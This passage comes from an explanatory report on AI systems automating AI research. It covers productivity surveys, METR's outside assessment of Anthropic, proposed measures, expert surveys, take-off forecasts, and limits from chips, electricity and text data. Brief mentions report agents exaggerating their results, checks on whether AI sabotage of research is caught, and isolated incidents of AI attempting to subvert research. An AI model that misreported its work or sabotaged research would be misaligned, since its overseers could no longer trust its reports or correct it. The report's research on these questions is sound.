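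Some researchers avoid the review bottleneck by reviewing less. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who "barely" looks at raw code any more and thinks his colleagues are losing the ability and will to take real ownership of research that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues also found that reviewers of leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line as the amount of code grows. Reviewing less keeps the loop moving, but it may let through mistakes that slow the loop down later. The experiments in which agents exaggerated their results suggest that this risk is real.

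### From faster staff to faster progress

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues used this survey to estimate the strength of the loop. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey that Anthropic used to assess risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because developers struggle to answer such questions accurately.

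Even a real fourfold productivity gain would speed up AI progress by less than four times, since progress also depends on computing power. Estimates differ on how large a gain would double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that this would happen if everyone worked about five times as fast, and gives a figure of around eight times for a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about a fortyfold gain, which Redwood Research finds hard to believe. The table shows what each estimate implies if progress rises as a fixed power of the speed at which people work.

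| Source of estimate | Work speed-up that doubles progress | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Progress if staff are twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

The same survey answer is therefore compatible with a modest speed-up or a near doubling. By the summer, Anthropic saw a larger speed-up. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

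The best outside check came in November. Researchers from METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the conclusions.

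METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, gives the details. The main measurement, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

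This is stronger evidence than any company's own figures, and it broadly supports Amodei, who wrote in September that AI's ability to build its successors was the main reason for faster progress. But it doesn't show that the loop has crossed the onset threshold. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 2, and AI supplies 0.8 of the extra unit. AI then accounts for 40 per cent of current progress. When a chain reaction has a constant outside supply of new events and has settled to a steady rate, the share of events caused by earlier events equals the multiplication factor k. If AI progress works the same way, k would be 0.4, far below the threshold of 1.

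The real loop has not reached a steady state. The newest models have not yet had their full effect on their successors, and the feedback may be getting stronger, so k could be higher now. The calculation shows only that speed can double while k is well below the threshold.

The pace of progress can also double for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories started to build reasoning models and rely more on reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts at about that time, so the acceleration at Anthropic would be a second one. The earlier acceleration was about as large, but it came from a change of method at a time when AI agents could do very little research.

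In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which marks a level of concern and is distinct from the onset threshold.

### What companies could measure

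Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what the effects are. They expect each measure to be misleading alone and more useful in combination. For example, if a company's spending shifts from salaries to chips, AI may be replacing staff, or the company may be training larger models. If the number of researchers also fell, the first explanation would be more likely.

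Bodkin and colleagues list what Anthropic and OpenAI had published by October 2026. The table compares the fourteen measures with that list and the other evidence described so far.

| Proposed measure | What is public |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Companies publish many |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | A few, such as METR's |
| Whether a company's checks catch an AI told to sabotage research | Some related experiments |
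| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Companies publish many |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Outside estimates |
| Staff views on how much AI helps | Anthropic's poll |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | A hint from OpenAI's data on planning |
| How researchers spend their time | Not on the list |
| Share of AI-written work with defects | Anthropic's study of past bugs, in part |
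| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Reports of single incidents |
| Number and performance of researchers | Outside estimates of numbers |
| How a company divides its compute | Anthropic's snapshot; outside estimates for OpenAI |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Not on the list |
| What AI may do without human approval | Not on the list |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The figure that drew the most attention was that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI R&D work (e.g. Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.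 Claude at least collaborates in more than 90 per cent of the work.

In the example from Jones's model of bottlenecks, infinitely productive machines could speed up progress at most 2.25 times if they did only the tasks that machines do now, and at most fourfold if they also took over 25 per cent of the human tasks. Taking over that quarter raises the maximum speedup by a factor of only about 1.8. Claude has not fully taken over its 26 per cent, because people still supervise it. The change in this share from year to year would be more informative than its present level, because it would show whether the remaining human tasks are hard to automate.

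Of the fourteen measures, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given score comes closest to measuring the loop itself. But Burtsev's reproduction number requires the fraction of each gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and none of the measures provides it. Bodkin and colleagues add that neither company has said at what value of any published measure it would slow down.

### Surveys and interviews

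The largest survey to ask about the argument itself dates from autumn 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers. The survey asked some of them how likely it was that a version of Good's argument was broadly correct. In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

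| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

29 per cent thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and 47 per cent thought the opposite. Experts are divided, and as a group they neither dismiss the idea nor take it for granted, though both claims are common.

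These researchers knew a lot about AI but had no special knowledge of how returns to research change when machines do it. Their answers also depended heavily on how the survey worded its questions. Their combined estimate for an even chance was 2047 when the question was when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 when it was when machines could fully automate every occupation. The questions are similar enough that the gap of almost seventy years is better evidence of the difficulty of forecasting than of anything about AI.

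Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities in August and September 2025, and published *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in March 2026. The participants largely agreed that AI would develop from an assistant into a system that could do AI research by itself. They disagreed about what would happen next, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory researchers.

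That split has two natural explanations. Laboratory staff see unreleased models and may know something the academics don't. They also chose to work at companies whose plans depend on fast progress, and many own shares in them. Twenty-five interviews aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, 14 of the 25 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Several doubted that anyone could define a useful warning line for it, and one said that the more concrete such a line became, the less it had to do with the explosion people were worried about. For example, speed is much easier to measure than the onset threshold, but the two are different.

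### Forecasts of a fast take-off

Forecasting the speed of a take-off requires a unit of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of algorithms. If a model is trained with twice the computing power of an earlier one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same result, it has four times the effective compute. The unit becomes vague when two models differ so much that no single test suits both, as they would in a take-off.

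The best-known fast forecast accompanied *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project. It has four milestones, each with a guess at how much faster AI research would go than with people alone:

| Milestone | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times |
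| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times |

The forecasters estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and divided that time by the speed-up. For example, a step that would take people twenty years takes less than ten months at 25 times the speed. Their median estimate for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about one year, with very wide uncertainty.

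The method has the virtue of being clear and easy to criticize. Its forecast depends almost entirely on the later speed-ups, which no observations have tested. If slow experiments held research to 25 times the human speed, the last step could take ten times as long or more. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a more detailed model that put the full automation of coding several years later, mainly because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. The 2026 evidence from Anthropic favors an earlier date.

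Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) starts when AI can fully replace human AI researchers, and assumes that the supply of chips stays fixed. The speed and size of the explosion then depend on three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up of software progress (2 to 32 times), the returns to research r (0.4 to 3.6), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits (a factor of a million to ten thousand trillion). Davidson and Houlden drew values at random from these ranges and adjusted the results by judgement. They guessed there was about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

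The 60 per cent is higher than the chance of about 50 per cent that Forethought gives for software progress accelerating by itself. It can be higher because making several years' progress in one year needs a large initial speed-up but doesn't require the loop to cross the onset threshold. Suppose software normally supplies half of AI progress, and full automation makes software progress eight times as fast. Even if r is exactly 1, so that there is no further acceleration, the next year brings four years' worth of progress. The ten-year case is much harder to reach without crossing the threshold.

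### Forecasts of a slow one

Sceptics mostly accept that AI will do more and more of the research, but they doubt that research is what limits progress. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, responded to Anthropic's post by pointing to "data and compute bottlenecks", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The policy researcher Miles Brundage was also unconvinced by the enthusiasm for recursive self-improvement, and Arun Rao of UCLA expected "a longer journey" than Anthropic does.

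Barnett's co-founder Ege Erdil gave the fullest version of this view in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). His median estimate for when AI could do any remote job was around 2045. He thought an explosion driven by software alone was unlikely, because past algorithms had improved while the computing power available for experiments grew enormously. This argument concerns assumption 4, and the data on how well researchers can replace computing power are too poor to refute it. Mechanize makes training environments for AI agents, so its founders also stand to benefit from the view that progress needs more data.

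In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI's effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did. They stressed the time that people and organizations take to adopt a technology and learn from its real-world use. This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for AI research, where the developers and the first users work in the same building. OpenAI's researchers went from modest use of agents to more than $600 worth a day in under eight months.

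DeepLearning.AI considers recursive self-improvement "distant" and several breakthroughs away. It gives no date or model, and it opposes a pause, so it has a position to defend, as Anthropic does. Its most useful point is that there is a gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that run the whole enterprise. The laboratories' own figures on planning and human intervention support that point as of 2026. The fast and slow forecasts differ on whether the gap will last, and none of them has a good way to measure it.

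### How well the forecasters have done

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of the year, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

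Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts were mostly close to the results. On FrontierMath, for example, forecasters predicted 40 per cent and models scored 40.7 per cent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62 per cent and models scored 82 per cent. Most of the large errors that Todd found therefore seem to come from 2026.

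This record is a good reason to trust company leaders' short-term forecasts more than many people did, and to be wary of anyone who is confident that progress will be slow. It isn't evidence of an explosion, because it compares progress with what people expected rather than with earlier progress. If forecasters expect a quantity to double every year and it doubles every eight months, their error will keep growing even though the doubling time never changes. After eighteen months, they expect 2.8 times the starting value and see 4.8 times.

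The quantities that Todd scored also measure the self-improvement loop only indirectly. Revenue depends on how many people buy AI, and a test score can jump when models become able to solve most of the test's problems, then stop at 100 per cent. Both can rise because companies bought more chips. To show that the loop was reinforcing itself, a forecaster would have to correctly predict, for several models in a row, how much each one speeds up work on the next, after accounting for the supply of chips.

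## Chips, electricity and data: the resources actually used

Outsiders can count the supply of AI chips fairly well because the companies that make them report their sales. They can also estimate how much electricity the chips need and, less reliably, how much text the largest models learn from. These measurements are relevant to assumption 7, that energy, chips, materials and data last long enough, and can be used to test the resource claim.

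### Two growth rates for chips

Chips accumulate, because each one stays in use until it fails or a newer one makes it uneconomical to run. Their total number can grow only as fast as factories can make new ones.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimate that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

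Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reports much faster growth in the capacity to run AI agents. The two estimates seem to conflict, since both rely on the same kind of sales data.

Li counts all chips sold to date, not just each quarter's sales, but this difference matters little. If sales in four successive years are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units, the totals are 1, 7, 22 and 59.5, so in the last year sales grow 2.5-fold and the total grows 2.7-fold. The real figures are similar. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's total AI computing power tripled while yearly additions grew 2.7-fold. In the period Li studied, total computing power grew 2.6-fold.

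The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from what the newer chips do well. To produce each word, a language model has to read its weights and a record of the conversation so far from the chip's memory. Agents work through very long records, so the chip's arithmetic units often sit idle while data arrives. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li therefore counts memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed.

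For example, an old chip might do 100 units of arithmetic a second but have only enough memory bandwidth for 30 units of agent work. A new chip that does 200 units of arithmetic and has four times the bandwidth could do 120 units of agent work. Agent work would quadruple while arithmetic speed only doubled. Agent work can't outpace arithmetic for long, because the new chip's arithmetic speed limits it to 200 units of agent work however fast its memory becomes. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

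While the gap lasts, a company can add artificial researchers faster than it can add computing power for their experiments. How much that speeds up research depends on how well labour can replace computing power, which couldn't be determined from the historical data.

In some places, demand for computing is growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, at public prices, has recently doubled about every month, while capacity that grows 4.6-fold a year doubles about every five and a half months. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that a shortage is likely soon if such trends continue, especially for agents. It predicts that the best models will become more expensive and ordinary users will move to smaller ones. In such a shortage, the price of computing rises until demand matches what the chips can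 supply.

Money could also slow the growth. Spending on data centres and their equipment reached 1.4 per cent of US economic output in early 2026, twice the earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Six more doublings would bring the share to about 90 per cent, so spending growth must slow to the growth rate of the economy well before then. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. However, a later case study of Anthropic found that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

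### Electricity and the seven doublings

As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2, the largest in September, has about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so Colossus 2 could easily still be the larger of the two.

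The record for power at a single data centre site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site now under construction should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which would lengthen the doubling time to about sixteen months. Builders can go from empty land to a working data centre in under two years, so a project that has not yet started could still reach that power sooner, but not much sooner.

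For AI as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW), close to New York State's peak demand. The estimate includes cooling and other equipment and assumes that every chip runs at full power, so actual use is lower. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, gives 0.4 GW for 2020, 4.3 GW for 2023 and an expected 21 GW for 2025. Ostrovsky (2026) says in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year.

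Nachtrieb and Smith used a growth rate of only 15 per cent a year, which is in line with forecasts for all data centres, including many that do little AI work. Even for data centres in general, Our World in Data shows two widely different sets of estimates, partly because the higher set includes cryptocurrency mining.

The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 3,500 GW on average. That is 117 times 30 GW, or slightly less than seven doublings:

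| End of year | AI power if it doubles every year | Share of present world generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 GW | 0.9% |
| 2027 | 120 GW | 3.4% |
| 2029 | 480 GW | 14% |
| 2030 | 960 GW | 27% |
| 2031 | 1,920 GW | 55% |
| 2032 | 3,840 GW | 110% |

If AI chips draw only half their rated power, the table shifts by one year. The growth rate matters much more, and forecasters don't expect annual doubling to last. The ITU report cites a RAND forecast of up to 327 GW in 2030, about a third of the figure in the table. Ostrovsky thinks American AI data centres could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade.

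The scenario in the last row can't happen unless the world builds many more power stations. But electricity is generated continuously, so the supply would not run out in 2032. AI companies would compete for it with factories and households, the price would rise, and AI's power use could grow only as fast as people built new generating capacity or gave up existing uses.

A limit on power would slow the growth of AI a great deal but not stop it. World electricity generation has recently grown by 3 or 4 per cent a year. If growth in AI's power use slowed from doubling every year to 4 per cent, computing would still grow faster than that, because newer chips do more work per watt. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of leading machines had doubled every nine months and their power needs every twelve, which implies a gain of about 26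 per cent a year in work per watt. For the largest sites since 2024, Epoch AI's doubling times of seven months for computing and ten for power imply about 43 per cent. Total computing would then grow by 31 to 49 per cent a year, doubling every two years or so, and better algorithms would add to those gains.

So far, companies have used efficiency gains to do more work. Ostrovsky says that larger models and greater demand have outweighed the savings. This is the rebound effect that Pueyo described, though much milder than in his unrestrained economy.

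The power shortages that companies face are local. Many have had to wait for a grid connection and have installed gas turbines on site instead. For example, xAI, which develops the Grok models, opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. Training a leading model could take 10 gigawatts by 2030 if trends continue, more than the roughly 7 gigawatts that the largest power station in the United States can supply. Developers would probably then train one model across several sites connected by optical fibre.

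Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably be able to generate more electricity, because power costs little compared with chips, and companies that can pay for the chips can also pay for the power. He mentions an estimate that the grid has room for another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at times of peak demand, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent. He adds that they would already be doing this if it were easy.

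Some of this flow of electricity draws on a finite stock, because gas turbines burn natural gas. But data centres can run on electricity from any source, so solar panels or nuclear reactors can replace the turbines.

### Text and the closest parallel to an exhaustion point

Of all the inputs to AI, human-written text looks most like the stock in the resource claim. *Will we run out of data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, first released in 2022 and revised in 2024, estimates that public human text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes poor-quality text and takes into account that training a model on good text several times can be useful.

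"Will we run out of data?" projects that, if trends continue, some time between 2026 and 2032 a single training run will use as much text as the whole stock of public human-written text. The date would be slightly earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. If the largest training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, they will reach 300 trillion tokens after about three and a half years, near the end of 2027. A stock of text ten times as large would delay this by only 2.6 years.

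A single training run eventually uses the whole supply of human text. The text remains available for later runs, but developers can no longer improve a model by adding more of it. People also keep writing, so the supply grows, though much more slowly than training sets have.

The trend continued for at least a year. In spring 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3. Some of that text came from earlier Qwen models. Few leading developers now publish such figures, so outsiders can't be certain how close the largest training runs have come to the limit.

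Computing power gives a rough idea. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. A common rule of thumb from 2022 says that a model with N parameters should learn from about 20N tokens. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, which makes

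6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Setting this equal to 9.4 × 10²⁶ gives an N of about 2.8 trillion and a training set of about 56 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the estimated stock. Under this rule, the text needed grows with the square root of computation, so it roughly doubles each year and would reach 300 trillion tokens around the start of 2029. Astra's actual figure could be quite different, because developers often depart from the rule and now use part of their computing for other kinds of training.

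Those other kinds of data are the main change since the forecast. In reinforcement learning, models now practise on mathematical problems and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers also have models write explanations, exercises and new versions of existing documents. With this synthetic data, companies can use chips and electricity to keep producing part of their data supply, rather than relying only on what people have already written.

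Whether synthetic text can replace human text depends on how it is checked. In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained over successive generations on earlier models' output gradually lose the rarer features of the original data. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the human data and adding the synthetic text to it can avoid this "model collapse". Neither experiment included a reliable test of whether each new piece of text was correct. A proof checker or a software test suite provides one, and so adds information that the model didn't already have.

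A shortage of good data has not prevented very fast progress in mathematics and programming. It would probably slow progress most in open-ended research, because the AI agents in the experiments lacked judgement, and there is no comparable source of data for teaching it.

In a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined computing power, electricity and data, and judged that companies could probably overcome the limits on all three until 2030.

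### Three loops with different limits

AI systems could also increase the supply of some of these resources. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought describe three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software for AI, designs better chips, or runs the robots that build chip factories and everything the factories need. The table gives their rough estimates of how long each loop takes, how likely it is to accelerate by itself once AI does all the work, and how far it could multiply effective compute before nearing physical limits.

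| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | 10¹² (40 doublings) |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶ (20 doublings) |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵ on Earth (17 doublings) |

They expect AI to automate the loops in this order, so the loop that starts first is also the fastest and the least likely to sustain itself. Software and chip technology together have a 75 per cent chance of accelerating, and all three loops together have a 90 per cent chance.

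The resource claim applies only to the chip production loop, which has to consume more energy and materials as it grows. Better software needs no extra chips or electricity, and better chip designs mostly get more computation from the same power.

The estimates of room for growth differ a lot in quality. For software, Forethought assumes that the first AI to match the best human experts will take 10²⁹ calculations to train. A person learns with roughly 10²⁴, so software could become 10⁵ times more efficient before it matched the brain. The other factor of 10⁷ is for improvement beyond the brain, which Forethought says is very uncertain. Even without that factor, about 17 doublings remain.

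The limit for chips has a firmer basis in physics. An improvement of about 100 times seems possible with the current kind of chip. The rest would require new technology that approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer can use to erase one bit of information. Computers that never erased anything could in principle go below this limit.

The energy that people can capture limits chip production. A hundred thousand times the 30 gigawatts of 2025 would be 3,000 terawatts, about 150 times the world's present total energy use and nearly 2 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If all of it came from fusion, the waste heat would average almost 6 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about one and a half times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add much less heat, because the panels would mostly absorb sunlight that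 would have warmed the ground anyway. Forethought thinks expanding into space could allow a further increase by a factor of 10⁹.

A take-off could pause between feedback loops. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then stalls. Growth resumes only slowly, as AI systems begin to design chips and build factories. The pause would come from waiting for factories, while most of the world's energy and materials remained unused, but observers might mistake it for the end of the explosion.

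### Industry that builds more of itself

The exhaustion formula assumes a fixed stock, but an industry that copies itself can enlarge its own supply. If a set of robots, mines, solar farms and factories runs on 1 GW, and every set builds a complete copy of itself each year, there would be 1,024 sets running on 1,024 GW after ten years. Their solar farms would increase the power supply as fast as demand grew, so the robots would be no closer to a shortage in the tenth year than in the first. Land, sunlight, waste heat and the ores they can't recycle would eventually limit their growth.

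Forethought considers the production loop the most likely to sustain itself, because twice as many robots can build twice as many things, including robots. Growth is therefore at least exponential, and any improvement in the robots makes it faster. Materials could become harder to extract, but in the past, innovation has more than made up for this.

The argument is a good one about the direction of growth, but we can learn little from it about the pace. Solar panels today take about a year to produce the energy that went into making them, so an industry that ran on them could not double much faster than once a year, even if it put all its electricity into new panels. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in days. This shows that matter can be arranged to copy a computer quickly, but a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and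 nobody knows how to build a chip factory that multiplies as fast as insects do.

People who doubt that industry could expand so fast usually point to its slowest parts. In 2021 the International Energy Agency found that major mines had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and each machine has over 100,000 parts. If a self-copying industry must contain every machine it needs, its doubling time includes the time to copy these machines.

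Forethought replies that AI would automate the quick steps first, and the resulting progress would shorten the slow ones. This is plausible for drilling, surveying and assembling machines, and builders already put up data centres quickly when money is plentiful. The argument is less convincing for delays that don't come from a lack of technology, which is why Forethought leaves regulation and conflict out of its probabilities.

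Permits can cause such delays. In November 2026 Belgium halted a nearly finished Google data centre at Farciennes because the project had lost its amended permit, according to a news digest that cites the *Guardian* (Linford, 2026, *Belgium halts Google's data center as permits reshape AI*). More intelligent machines could have built it sooner, but they would still have needed the permit.

A company that is refused a permit for a data centre in one country can build in another. Forethought expects that an explosion that depends on heavy industry would favour places with a strong industrial base and looser rules, such as China and the Gulf states. But Mantell and Stewart report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Governments have much more control over the production steps that can't move to another country.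 The Dutch government, for example, could hold up new chip factories almost everywhere by stopping ASML's exports.
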